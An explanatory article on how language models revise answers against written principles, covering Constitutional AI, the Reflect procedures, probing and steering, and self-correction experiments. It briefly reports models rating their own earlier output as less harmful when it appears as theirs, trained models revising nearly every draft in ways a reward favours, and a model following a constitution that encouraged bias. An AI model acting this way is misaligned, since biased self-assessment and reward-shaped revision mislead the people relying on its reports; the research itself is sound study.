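# What changes when a language model revises its answer against a principle

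## What a revision is and how to tell what it changed

Chat assistants are built on large language models, which are computer programs that continue text. People often ask an assistant to revise an answer by shortening it, checking it for errors or bringing it into line with a rule. This last kind of request is for revision against a principle. The model's first answer is the draft, and the principle is a written rule or value that the answer should satisfy, such as "do not rely on stereotypes". The model may write a critique, an assessment of the draft. It then writes the revision, a new answer produced with the draft and any critique as part of its input. Some developers also train models on revised answers, guided by a set of principles called a constitution.

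Suppose a manager asks a model which of two applicants should get a sales job that involves travel. Daniel knows the region. Maria has managed a larger team, and her file also mentions that she has two small children. The model's draft recommends Daniel "because Maria has young children and will find the travel hard". The manager replies that advice should not rely on stereotypes and asks for a rewrite. The second answer doesn't mention children. Saying that the model has changed its mind could mean several different things, some much easier to check than others.

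### A second answer from a longer text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind most current chat models, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. In each layer, one component brings in information from earlier tokens, another transforms the result, and both add their output to the list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of models, describes this running sum as a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to. The list at one token position and one layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the final hidden state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next token.

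The numbers that fix how each layer computes are the weights. Training sets them, and writing an answer leaves them alone.

A conversation runs on the same loop. In 2024 the programmer Simon Willison suggested thinking of a language model as a stateless function that takes a text and works out what comes next. OpenAI's developer documentation also describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". Programmers who connect their software to Anthropic's Claude models normally send the whole conversation every time, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. So when the manager asks for a rewrite, the model receives the original request, the draft and the objection as one longer text, its context, and continues from there. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes feedback as an addition to the prompt that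 shifts the output towards whatever suits the combined input.

The model may therefore be revising an answer it didn't write. Anthropic tells programmers that they may write the assistant's earlier turns themselves, so somebody could type the sentence about Maria's children, label it as the assistant's, and ask for a revision. This lets a researcher hold the draft fixed and vary only the request that follows it.

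The contents of the context also vary by product. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. According to a version of Anthropic's *Context windows* from the time of Claude Opus 4.6, the company's system strips this reasoning before the next turn. On newer models, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, usable reasoning stays in the context if the programmer sends it back. If the reasoning is gone, the model has only the visible conversation to use when its revision explains why the draft favoured Daniel.

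The revision's influence ends with the conversation. If the manager opens a new chat tomorrow, the model will have the same weights and an empty context, and may well make the remark about Maria's children again. Memory features change this a little. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that draws notes from a user's past ChatGPT conversations and supplies them as context in later ones. A note that this user wants hiring advice free of stereotypes could change tomorrow's answer, but only as extra input, since the weights change only if a developer trains the model further.

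### Five things that could change

Suppose the revision reads, "Daniel may be the stronger choice, given the demands of the role." Comparing the two texts side by side is enough to show that the wording has changed, but not that the principle caused the change. Software usually picks tokens with some randomness, so a second run without any principle would differ too. The recommendation is still Daniel, and "the demands of the role" may be a politer version of the old argument about travel.

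The *verdict* is the recommendation. To see whether it changed, a researcher extracts it from each text and compares the two. Even this comparison can mislead. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports a run in which a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, got 533 of 1,319 school arithmetic problems right before revision and the same 533 right after it. The procedure asked for a decision to keep or change each draft but defaulted to keeping it, and 432 of the drafts were kept by default, so the identical result doesn't show that the model's answers were settled.

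A revision can also keep the verdict and replace the *stated reasons*, as in "Daniel, because he knows the region." A reader can see that the reasons are new, but can't tell from the text whether they are faithful, meaning that they produced the answer. One test is to move the two children from Maria's file to Daniel's, keep everything else the same, and ask again with the same principle in the context. If the model now recommends Maria, the children still affect its advice, whatever reasons it states. If it still recommends Daniel, the result is ambiguous, because his knowledge of the region may decide the matter or the model may count children against mothers only. Telling these apart requires another version with the names exchanged.

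A token's *hidden states* depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a request to revise cannot alter the hidden states behind the draft. Researchers instead compare the states for the draft's tokens with those for the revision's. These always differ, because the revision has different words and a longer context. Useful evidence would show that the difference is in a direction related to the principle, and that this direction affects what the model writes.

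The *weights* stay the same throughout a conversation, and comparing the stored numbers would confirm it. If a developer later trains the model on revised answers, the weights will change, but the model's behaviour may or may not change with them. To find out, the developer can give the retrained model a new hiring question, with no principle in the context, and look at its draft. The model could reproduce the phrasing of its training examples and still rate an applicant lower for having children.

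Few inferences from one level to another are safe. If the verdict changes, the words must have changed, and if the words change, either the hidden states or the random pick must have been different. The reverse inferences don't hold. Hidden states can change a good deal while the answer stays the same, partly because they hold more information than the output reveals. *What do your logits know?* (2026), a study of how much of that information reaches the output, notes that earlier probing research had found information in hidden states beyond the next-token predictions.

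### Right answers, wrong answers and questions without a key

When a question has a known correct answer, a second answer has four possible outcomes: right stays right, wrong stays wrong, right becomes wrong, or wrong becomes right. Zhang counted all four for 29 open models on arithmetic, reading comprehension and causal inference. None of these tasks involves a principle, but they show why the four counts matter.

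| Outcome | Llama-3.1-8B, school arithmetic | Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right stays right | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right becomes wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong becomes right | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong stays wrong | 708 | 227 |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models repaired 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller one spoiled 19.1% of its right answers and the larger one only 5.4%, yet the larger one ended up worse off. The explanation is in the starting point. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, then

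change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × share of wrong answers repaired − *a* × share of right answers spoiled.

Zhang calls the share of wrong answers that revision fixes the recovery rate, and the share of right answers that it spoils the harm rate. When the second answer follows a challenge from a user, the matching terms are correction rate and cave rate. The larger model began with 89.3% of its answers right, so revision could spoil far more answers than it could fix. At that model's recovery and harm rates, revision breaks even at a starting accuracy of about 86.5%.

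The outcome also depends on what information the model has when it revises. Intrinsic self-correction is revision with no outside information about whether the draft was right. External feedback is information from outside the model, such as a test result, a tool's output or the correct answer. Huang and colleagues compared revision with and without such feedback on school arithmetic, using GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. The model scored 75.9% before revising. When the researchers used the answer key to stop revision as soon as an answer was right, the score rose to 84.3%. Without the key, it fell to 75.1% after one round and 74.7% after two. The key prevented the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, a protection it lacks when revising alone.

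A principle such as "Do not rely on stereotypes" is not external feedback in this sense, because it sets a standard for the draft without indicating whether the draft met it.

The hiring case has no answer key either. Sensible managers could prefer regional knowledge or experience with a larger team, so nobody can call a switch from Daniel to Maria a repair or a spoiled answer without defending a standard for choosing between them. People may also disagree about what the principle demands, such as whether it is a stereotype to ask both applicants about travel. And the draft may have reached an acceptable verdict on bad grounds, but a score for verdicts alone would still count it as right. Some moral questions do have an answer key. If the law required a licence that only Maria held, the four outcomes would apply again. For the rest, researchers tend to score something narrower. In *Intrinsic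 Self-Correction in LLMs*, for example, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite text so that it was respectful and non-toxic, and measured toxicity with two automatic classifiers. A lower toxicity score reflects a real change in the text, but a courteous rejection of Maria because she has children would score just as low.

### Reading and moving hidden states

A hidden state in a current model holds thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average hidden state is (1, 4, 2) over the draft and (4, 4, 6) over the revision. Subtracting the first from the second gives the shift, (3, 0, 4). Suppose also that researchers have found a direction, (4, 0, 3), that leads from text with stereotypes towards text without them.

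Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. Both lengths here are 5, so the result is (12 + 0 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, and −1 the opposite direction. The size of a shift doesn't affect the score. A shift ten times smaller, (0.3, 0, 0.4), also scores 0.96, so a very small movement can have a high cosine.

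Lee and colleagues computed this quantity for six open models with roughly 2.6 to 7 billion weights. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has an expected value of zero and a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, so even a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from chance. But random directions are a weak baseline, because a rewrite for brevity might shift the hidden states in a similar direction. Attributing the shift to the principle would require a comparison with that kind of rewrite.

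A linear probe instead tests whether a simple classifier can read some property from the hidden states. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a model that translates between English and French. Nobody can tell from the raw numbers in its first layer which language the input was in, so researchers train a small classifier on many labelled examples and see whether its error falls. A linear probe multiplies each entry in the hidden state by a weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold. With weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.5 and a threshold of zero, the draft above scores −2.5 and the revision scores 1, so the probe would label the draft "stereotype" and the revision "no stereotype".

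The main limit of a probe is that it can read information the model doesn't use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces this problem to the way researchers build probes. They train the model on one task and the probe separately on another, so the probe's success doesn't show that the property affects the model's output. Belinkov cites an experiment in which a probe could learn to predict a property that was useless for the model's own task. In the hiring case, a probe could probably read "Maria has children" from the model's states during the revision, since the file is still in the context, but that would not show that the fact affected the recommendation. A probe for stereotypes might even be responding to the word "stereotypes" in the manager's objection.

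Researchers can narrow the gap by training the probe on random labels as a control. If it learns those just as well, it is memorising. They can also delete the probe's direction from the hidden states. If the advice then changes, the deleted information probably mattered. If it doesn't, Barez and colleagues warn that the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

Researchers can also change the hidden states with a steering vector. They average the hidden states over two contrasting sets of texts, subtract one average from the other, and add a multiple of the difference to the hidden states while the model writes. Lee and colleagues built theirs from 4,000 toxic and 4,000 non-toxic prompts. In the toy example, adding (4, 0, 3) to the draft's (1, 4, 2) gives (5, 4, 5). If a model steered this way stopped mentioning Maria's children with no principle in its context, the direction would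 have a causal effect on the output. It might also affect other things, since steering can disturb several features at once, as Barez and colleagues point out. The result would not show that the written principle works through the same direction. To test that, researchers would have to block the direction during an ordinary revision and see whether the remark about the children comes back.

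## What the principle and the critique contribute

When the manager asks for a rewrite without stereotypes, the model gets a principle and a request to write again. Some procedures also make it write a critique first. Each of these could contribute to a better second answer, and the obvious test is to remove one and see how the revision changes. Researchers have done this with the critique, but there is less evidence about what the principle contributes.

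### The loop in Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) sets out the procedure that later systems adapt. The researchers began with a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers people prefer. People had rated this model's answers only for helpfulness, so it readily helped with harmful requests. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the draft recommends an app called VeryEasyHack, which the researchers made up.

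Software then adds a fixed critique request, which is for the model to identify ways in which the answer is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". The model writes that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The software next adds a fixed request to rewrite the answer without any such content, and the model produces a revision that advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble. The software then discards the draft, the critique and both requests, and attaches the revision to the user's original question. The result looks like any other question and answer, so the loop can run again on it.

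Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, each consisting of a critique request and a matching revision request, and the software drew one at random for every round. Many of the principles cover harm in general, while others cover narrower topics, such as misogyny, criminal advice or suitability for young children. The model sometimes wrote a revision where it should have written a critique, so the researchers put worked examples of both into the context. They ran four rounds on each prompt and later trained a model on the revisions.

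The principle appears twice in each round, in the critique request and in the revision request, so the model still has a principle to follow when the critique is left out.

### Revising without a critique

Bai and colleagues tried skipping the critique and asking for the revision straight after the draft. They scored the results with a separate model of 52 billion weights, trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would find less harmful. Small models scored better when they wrote a critique first. For large models there was no noticeable difference, although the critiqued revisions stayed slightly ahead.

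The researchers also read samples from their 52-billion-parameter model. Its critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. Even so, the revisions were generally less harmful than the drafts.

These results have two possible explanations. The first is that the critique's content adds little, because the model already has the draft, and the revision request already includes an instruction to remove harmful content. Small models would then gain from something else, perhaps from being given the principle twice. The second is that the critique's content does help, but only weaker models need it. A small model may have to write down that hacking invades privacy before it can use the point, while a large one can work this out in its hidden states as it writes the revision.

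Comparing revisions made with and without a critique can't show whether the critique's content helps or only the added text. A better test would give the model a critique of the same length written about a different draft. If small models improved just as much with the unrelated critique, the content of the original critique would not be the reason.

The critique may also shape individual revisions without changing the average score. In a sample from Bai and colleagues, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first revision refuses and mentions food banks. The second critique calls this answer "perfect", but the procedure requires a rewrite anyway, and the model makes small changes. The third critique is that the answer should say theft is illegal, which it already did. The third revision moves the illegality to the front and adds a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth critique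 is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although nobody in the conversation had mentioned a child, and the fourth revision removes it.

The last two critiques called for opposite changes, and the text changed accordingly both times. This is hard to explain if the critiques had no effect on the revisions. But the fourth critique seems to come from the principle on young children, whose revision request also asks for a more age-appropriate answer. The request alone might have had the same effect.

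Work on other tasks gives the second reading some support. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) trained critic models with a reward for critiques that led another model to a better revision. The trained critics beat earlier methods across dialogue, summarisation, question answering, mathematics and code. The reward could have taught the critics something only if critiques affected revisions, but it could have favoured useful form as well as useful content. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) found that, in machine translation, compressing or reorganising a critique changed how models revised, even though its score and main recommendation stayed the same.

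Accurate critiques don't guarantee a good revision either. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites *Feedback Friction*, a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues in which models kept wrong answers even after a critic with access to the correct answers gave them targeted critiques. According to *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), earlier evaluations typically tested whether a critique was plausible or whether the final revision was good. Neither test shows whether the revising model used the critique. An inaccurate critique followed by a harmless revision, a pattern Bai and colleagues saw repeatedly, would fail the first test and pass the second.

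Bai and colleagues kept the critiques in their procedure partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. If large models revise equally well without critiques, separate evidence is needed to show that critiques improve transparency.

### Changing the principle

The same paper varied how many principles the software could draw from, and found no significant effect on harmlessness scores. This is only weak evidence that the principle's wording hardly matters, because many of the 16 principles are nearly the same, so adding more may not change what the model is asked to do in a typical round. The score also measured harmlessness in general, so a revision that ignored a principle on misogyny but removed the hacking advice would still have scored well. The researchers expected a larger set to give more varied revisions, which was useful for later training.

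Changing the principle's content is more informative, and *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) came close to doing so. Its models answered each question once, with or without an added instruction, and had no draft to revise. The paper introduced this instruction-only version of moral self-correction, which isolates the principle from the rest of the loop.

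One test used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. For example, a model might read that a grandfather and a grandson were trying to book a cab, then have to choose which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The text doesn't include that information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Ganguli and colleagues compared the question alone with two variants, one that added a request to avoid bias and stereotypes, and one that added the same request and had the model write out how it would avoid them before choosing. In the largest model, with 175 billion weights, the request alone cut the bias score by about 43%, and the request with reasoning cut it by about 84%.

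Written reasoning therefore made a large difference to a large model, whereas a written critique had made almost none in Constitutional AI. This may be because a model picking option (a), (b) or (c) has to answer immediately unless it can write something first, while a model writing a revision has a whole paragraph in which to work. The reasoning prompt also mentioned bias and stereotyping a second time, so some of the gain may have come from repeating the principle.

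In another test, the model filled in a pronoun in sentences such as one about a nurse whose shift is ending. Without an instruction, the probability of a female pronoun correlated at about 0.6 with the share of women in the occupation. When the largest model was asked to avoid gender stereotypes and reasoned first, the correlation fell to about zero. When it was given the real employment percentages and asked to match them, the correlation rose to nearly one. A general signal to be careful can't explain why the two instructions moved the same model's answers to the same questions in opposite directions.

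But a model can move in the direction a principle calls for without meeting the principle's standard. In a third test, the model advised a law professor on whether to admit a student, and the researchers changed only the student's race. Without an instruction, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than an identical white one. When told to ignore race and to reason first, it was 7 points more likely to recommend the Black student. With the instruction but no reasoning step, the gap went from 15 points against Black students after 50 steps of RLHF training to 10 points in their favour after 1,000, even though the instruction called for equal treatment throughout. In the hiring case, a principle against stereotypes could likewise make the model favour Maria because she is a mother.

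Ganguli and colleagues found that the effect appeared at about 22 billion weights. That figure describes models from 2022 and early 2023, and *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes that it is a lower limit. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) casts more doubt on the ability itself, concluding that the models it studied made poor use of external feedback.

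### Reflect: revising only when a principle scores badly

Constitutional AI always prompts the model to revise its answer, even when the model has called that answer perfect in its critique. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a decision about whether to revise and uses a whole constitution at once. The model also has the constitution in its prompt when it writes the draft, so the draft is better to begin with.

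The model then rates its draft from 1 to 5 on every principle. If all the ratings are 3 or higher, the draft goes to the user unchanged. If any falls below 3, the model gets a further prompt to reason about the low-rated principles, critique the draft and then revise it, all in one go. Bell and colleagues ran this cycle once per question.

They tested it on 500 prompts from each of two collections and wrote a constitution for each collection. Many of the prompts were designed to provoke harmful answers. They chose odd principles so that the models would not already have learned them in training. The first constitution has twelve principles, which call for gentle humour, a postcolonial critique and attention to consequences seven generations ahead, among other things. The second has ten, which include working major events in US history into the answer.

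One parent, for instance, had been discussing how to get a child to do chores. Mistral-7B, a small open model, drafted a sensible checklist and rated it 1 for US history. In its critique, it suggested mentioning the Great Depression, a line from John F. Kennedy or the Underground Railroad, and its revision added the Depression and the Railroad. Both examples had appeared in the critique, which is fairly direct evidence that the model used it. The revision also dropped a paragraph telling the parent to find whatever suits the family. The model had given the draft credit for that advice when rating it against the principle on respecting different cultural norms.

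Bell and colleagues compared the procedure with the draft alone, which amounts to only placing the constitution in the prompt. GPT-4.1, a larger model than any in the main comparison, scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each principle, and the researchers counted a 1 or 2 as a violation.

| Constitution | Model | Score, constitution in prompt | Score, Reflect | Violations, constitution in prompt | Violations, Reflect |
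|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve principles | GPT-4.1-mini | 4.55 | 4.65 | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| Twelve principles | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2.90 | 4.16 | 47.3% | 13.3% |
| Twelve principles | Mistral-7B | 4.59 | 4.63 | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Ten principles | GPT-4.1-mini | 4.22 | 4.60 | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Ten principles | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3.94 | 4.41 | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Ten principles | Mistral-7B | 3.96 | 4.18 | 13.8% | 7.7% |

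Reflect did better in every comparison, and its largest gains tended to come on the hardest principles. Average scores can hide these gains. For example, GPT-4.1-mini's average score rose by only a tenth of a point under the twelve principles, but its violations fell by more than half.

Still, most of GPT-4.1-mini's improvement came from stating the principles in its prompt. In a separate test without the constitution, it averaged 1.68 against the same twelve principles. With the constitution in the prompt it averaged 4.55, and Reflect added another 0.10. This is unsurprising because principles like these ask for things, such as a postcolonial critique, that people rarely include in an answer unless asked. Claude Haiku 3.5 is the exception, with nearly half its ratings still in violation after it had seen the principles.

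Under the twelve principles, Reflect added 0.07 points for GPT-4.1, 0.10 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.51 for the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano. Smaller models appear to benefit more, as in Constitutional AI, but GPT-4.1 started at 4.85 out of 5 and had little left to gain. Reflect closed about 50% of the gap to a perfect score for GPT-4.1, 22% for mini and 56% for nano. That gives little support to the idea that only weak models benefit, at least from the procedure as a whole. Bell and colleagues did not report a version without the critique, so it is unclear how much of the gain it produced.

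Keeping some drafts seems useful, mainly because it saves tokens. Under the twelve principles, Reflect used five times as many tokens as putting the constitution in the prompt. An adapted version of an older method, Self-Refine, used almost ten times as many with one cycle and cut violations further, to 1.8%. But Self-Refine did worst under a constitution that asked only for honest, helpful and harmless answers, which GPT-4.1-mini mostly gave already. Violations were 0.27% with the constitution in the prompt, 0.20% with Reflect and 0.60% after one cycle of Self-Refine. These rates are very small, but they fit the worry that needless revision spoils good drafts.

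Two weaknesses in the scoring make it harder to judge what the principle contributes. Bell and colleagues suspect that the judge favours answers that name each principle explicitly, and a revision aimed at a list of principles is likely to name them. In its own ratings, the model also tends to report violations where the judge finds none, so some revisions address a fault that may not exist.

### Reflect-Reasoning: training the model to revise

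Reflect relies on a model's existing ability to follow such prompts. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, train that ability directly. The trained model receives a constitution and a question. In a single pass, it writes a draft, a short assessment and the word KEEP or REVISE, followed by a critique and a new answer if it chooses REVISE.

Training has two phases. In the first, the model learns the format from examples in which GPT-4.1 wrote the assessments, critiques and revisions. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards drafts that beat those of the untrained model and revisions that beat the model's own drafts, with a language model as judge. Each example comes with a random selection from 125 principles, so the model can't do well by memorising one constitution. The researchers then tested five open models, with roughly 7 to 32 billion weights,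 on 16 principles not used in training.

When another judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared answers, the trained models won 82.5% to 94.7% of the time, depending on the model, against untrained models with the constitution in their prompts. They won 66.8% to 86.9% of the time against untrained models running a version of Reflect. Both ranges count a tie as half a win. In a smaller check, people also preferred the trained models in about 85% of the comparisons with a clear majority. The judge was less reliable in the comparisons with Reflect. On the new principles, it matched the human majority 61% of the time in those comparisons, versus 97% when the untrained model only had the constitution in its prompt.

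Training nearly eliminated the separate decision about whether to revise. Across four of the models, the untrained versions running Reflect revised between 21% and 99% of their drafts, and the trained versions revised between 91% and 100%. The reward partly explains this, because a model that keeps its draft earns no reward for revision and misses the bonus for having both a good draft and a better revision. The test questions were also meant to make the principles hard to follow, so more drafts than usual may have needed work, but if a model revises every time, its choice to write REVISE provides no information.

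To test whether the trained models revised better or only more often, Bell and colleagues compared answers only on questions where both versions had revised. Tulu-3-8B's win rate fell only slightly, from 86.9% to 82.9%. Olmo-3.1-32B's dropped from 84.5% to 58.6%, though the lower figure comes from just 70 questions and its margin of error includes 50%. Much of that model's advantage apparently came from revising more often. Length is another possible explanation for the wins, since the trained models' final answers were about twice as long on average. When their answers were no longer than the competing ones, Tulu-3-8B still won about 76% of comparisons and Mistral-7B about 73%, but Olmo-3-7B won only 45%.

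A safety test in the same paper compared a constitution that encouraged bias with one that discouraged it. On ambiguous BBQ questions, an untrained model had bias scores of 0.302 and 0.04, respectively. After training, the scores were −0.006 and 0.012. The untrained model followed the principle it was given, as in Ganguli and colleagues' pronoun test. The trained model gave nearly unbiased answers under both constitutions, which is reassuring for safety but odd for a method meant to make models follow whatever principles they receive. The earlier Reflect procedure showed a milder form of this resistance. When "harmfulness" replaced "harmlessness" in the constitution, answers became more combative, but the model still didn't comply with the truly harmful requests.

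### Revision against an irrelevant principle

These reversed principles show that a principle's content can matter, but not how much of an ordinary improvement comes from the principle and how much from being asked to write again. Chat models have had a lot of training in giving inoffensive answers, so a request for a rewrite may be enough to get a less offensive answer, whatever reason is given.

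The missing control is a revision against a principle unrelated to the fault. In the hiring case, a researcher would ask for many rewrites of the same draft, the one that mentions Maria's children. The first group of requests would include the principle "do not rely on stereotypes", the second would include "give all distances in kilometres" in a sentence of similar length and tone, and the third would just ask for another version. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the remark about the children disappeared from 90 of 100 rewrites in the first group, 60 in the second and 55 in the third. Compared with the second group, the principle's content would account for 30 of the 90 removals, but a researcher who ran only the first group would have credited it with all 90.

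No published study appears to have run this control on moral revision. Reflect pairs some questions with irrelevant principles, such as a question about chores with a principle about US history, but the judge rewards the model for following the principles. The control would have to measure something the principle doesn't mention.

Research on code comes closer. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) tested small code models that repair their own errors, and compared real feedback with placebos that had the same form but lacked information about what had gone wrong. It credits the content of the feedback only if the real feedback does better than the placebo. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that operate software tools and tend to repeat a command they have just seen fail. When the researchers replaced the failed command in the record with a different one that had also failed, most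 of the effect disappeared. They also padded a neutral message to the length of the failure message, and found that part of the apparent effect of content was due to length. A critique also lengthens the context, so studies of principles need the same check.

The Constitutional AI data may already contain a rough version of the control, because the software assigned principles at random and some had little to do with the draft being revised. Constitutional AI reports harmlessness by the number of principles, not for each one separately. Comparing revisions of hacking advice under the principle on misogyny with those under the principle on criminal activity would give a first estimate, although the worked examples in the context might push both groups towards harmless answers.

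## Whether the model finds the fault in its own answer

The critiques in Constitutional AI were often inaccurate, but the revisions were generally better than the drafts, so finding a fault and repairing it may be separate abilities. Most experiments that test them separately use arithmetic and logic puzzles, where people agree on what the fault is.

### Finding an error and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested whether models that are now several generations old could find errors and whether they could correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. People without special training marked the first wrong step in solutions to four of the five kinds, and almost always agreed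 with one another.

The models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of five, found the exact step containing the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of cases. PaLM 2, which was checking its own work, did so in at most 24.7% of cases.

To test whether PaLM 2 could repair a wrong answer, the researchers supplied the location of the mistake. Software removed the wrong step, had the model write a different one, and let it continue from there. On the shuffled-object puzzles, this fixed 43.9% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.4% when the software went back to a random step. Across all five tasks, going back to the wrong step fixed 18% to 44% of wrong answers, while going back to a random step fixed 5% to 22%.

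The word "correct" in the title slightly overstates the result. PaLM 2 was never told that a step was wrong. It was given the solution up to that point and generated the next step again, with some randomness. The experiment shows that the model could often do better when it retried the right step, which isn't quite the same as understanding a criticism and acting on it.

Models also reported more mistakes in solutions that had none when the researchers had them judge every step separately or reason about each step first. Tyen and colleagues suspect that every extra check is another chance for a false alarm. A constitution with twelve principles gives a model twelve such chances, which may partly explain why models running Reflect reported violations that the judge didn't see.

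### The same error under another label

Chat software labels each piece of the context with a role: user, assistant (the model itself), tool (such as a calculator), or system (whoever set the assistant up). In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model overlooks an error because of where it appears, even when the model could easily check it.

Researchers had a model solve a problem and inserted a false claim into its reasoning, for instance that 5 × 16 = 96. The model continued for two turns, and the researchers kept only the problems on which it left the claim uncorrected. They then asked it to audit its reasoning and identify any wrong intermediate result before answering. In the comparison conditions, the model also received an exact copy of the claim just before the audit request. The copy came in a user message (with or without "Wait," in front),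 a calculator's output or a memory block inside a system message. A judge model then decided whether the response explicitly rejected the claim, regardless of its final answer.

The table gives the largest gain in each of the twelve settings, with 30 problems in each.

| Model | Task | Error flagged, audit request alone | Largest gain from an external label (points) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
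| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordering puzzles | 0% | +93.3 | User |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Arithmetic | 0% | +86.7 | Memory |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Ordering puzzles | 0% | +80.0 | User |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Arithmetic | 16.7% | +53.3 | Memory |
| Phi-4-14B | Arithmetic | 20.0% | +80.0 | Memory |
| Gemma-3-12B | Arithmetic | 30.0% | +66.7 | User or memory |
| GPT-4o | Arithmetic | 40.0% | +50.0 | User |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Arithmetic | 53.3% | +40.0 | User or memory |
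| Qwen3-30B (reasoning) | Arithmetic | 53.3% | +30.0 | Memory |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Arithmetic | 66.7% | +23.3 | Memory |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Multiple-choice logic | 66.7% | +16.7 (not significant) | Tool |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning) | Arithmetic | 76.7% | +16.7 (not significant) | User or memory |

The gain was statistically significant in ten of the twelve settings, where it ranged from 23 to 93 points, and it remained significant in nine after a correction for the number of comparisons. Not every label worked in every setting. For example, the calculator label added only 3.3 points for Llama on arithmetic.

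The two settings without a significant gain had high starting rates, so they had less room to improve. One of them used gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model (one trained to write out long reasoning before it answers). DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, rejected the false claim in all 57 trials of a smaller check, whatever the label. But Qwen3-30B, also a reasoning model, started at 53.3% and gained 30 points, so this kind of training doesn't always eliminate the gap.

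Chen and colleagues tested whether the second copy helped simply by drawing attention to the right line. On Qwen2.5-72B's arithmetic problems, a second copy inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate from 16.7% to 23.3%, whereas the memory block raised it to 70%. It's less clear that the role alone makes the difference. Brackets or a plain tag around the claim, with no role attached, gave rates of 33% to 40%, and a user message gave 43%. A system message with a nonsense word in place of "memory" gave only 30%, so much of the memory block's advantage came from the word "memory". That fits the researchers' explanation that the model needs a distinct thing it can name and reject, as in "the memory says X".

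The models usually didn't rely on errors they failed to flag. With only the audit request, Qwen2.5-72B flagged the error on 16.7% of the arithmetic problems but gave the right final answer on 76.7%. Llama-3.3-70B never flagged it and still got 70% right. The memory block raised Llama's flagging rate to 86.7%. Its share of right answers fell to 56.7%, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The label changed what the models wrote about the error but didn't clearly improve their answers.

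General warnings had little effect. When warned in the request that its previous thoughts might contain errors, Qwen2.5-72B flagged the false claim only 3.3% of the time. It tended to work the problem out again and continue. In a separate run, Self-Refine, the critique-and-rewrite method that Bell and colleagues adapted for comparison with Reflect, lowered Qwen2.5-72B's flagging rate from 30% to 6.7% but raised GPT-4o's from 31.6% to 63.2%. Requiring a critique therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will name the fault.

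Every claim in the experiment was false, so a model that objected to every claim in a memory block would have scored perfectly. Chen and colleagues did not measure how often the labels lead a model to reject a true claim. That matters for moral revision, where some drafts have no fault. The researchers also wrote the errors, and a model may spot a planted error more easily than one of its own.

### Stereotypes and toxicity

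A model can check a multiplication by doing it again, but it has no such procedure for checking whether its answer contains a stereotype. Its moral judgements also seem to depend on whether the material is presented as its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models tended to rate the same material, including essays on ethical questions, as less harmful or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn.

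*Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* tests more directly whether a model that corrects a moral fault can also recognise it. The researchers put three small open models (Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B, and an 8-billion-weight Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs) through repeated rounds of correction. At each round, they gave the model what they call a self-distinguishing task.

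The task had two versions. The first used BBQ stereotype questions whose right answer is that nobody can tell. The model reread the context and had to name the group that people generally stereotype. For example, one context mentioned two friends, one bisexual and one gay, and the model had to pick one. The second version was about toxicity and used sentences the model had completed and then revised. The researchers took two completions at random from the same series of revisions and asked the model which was less toxic, or whether they were the same.

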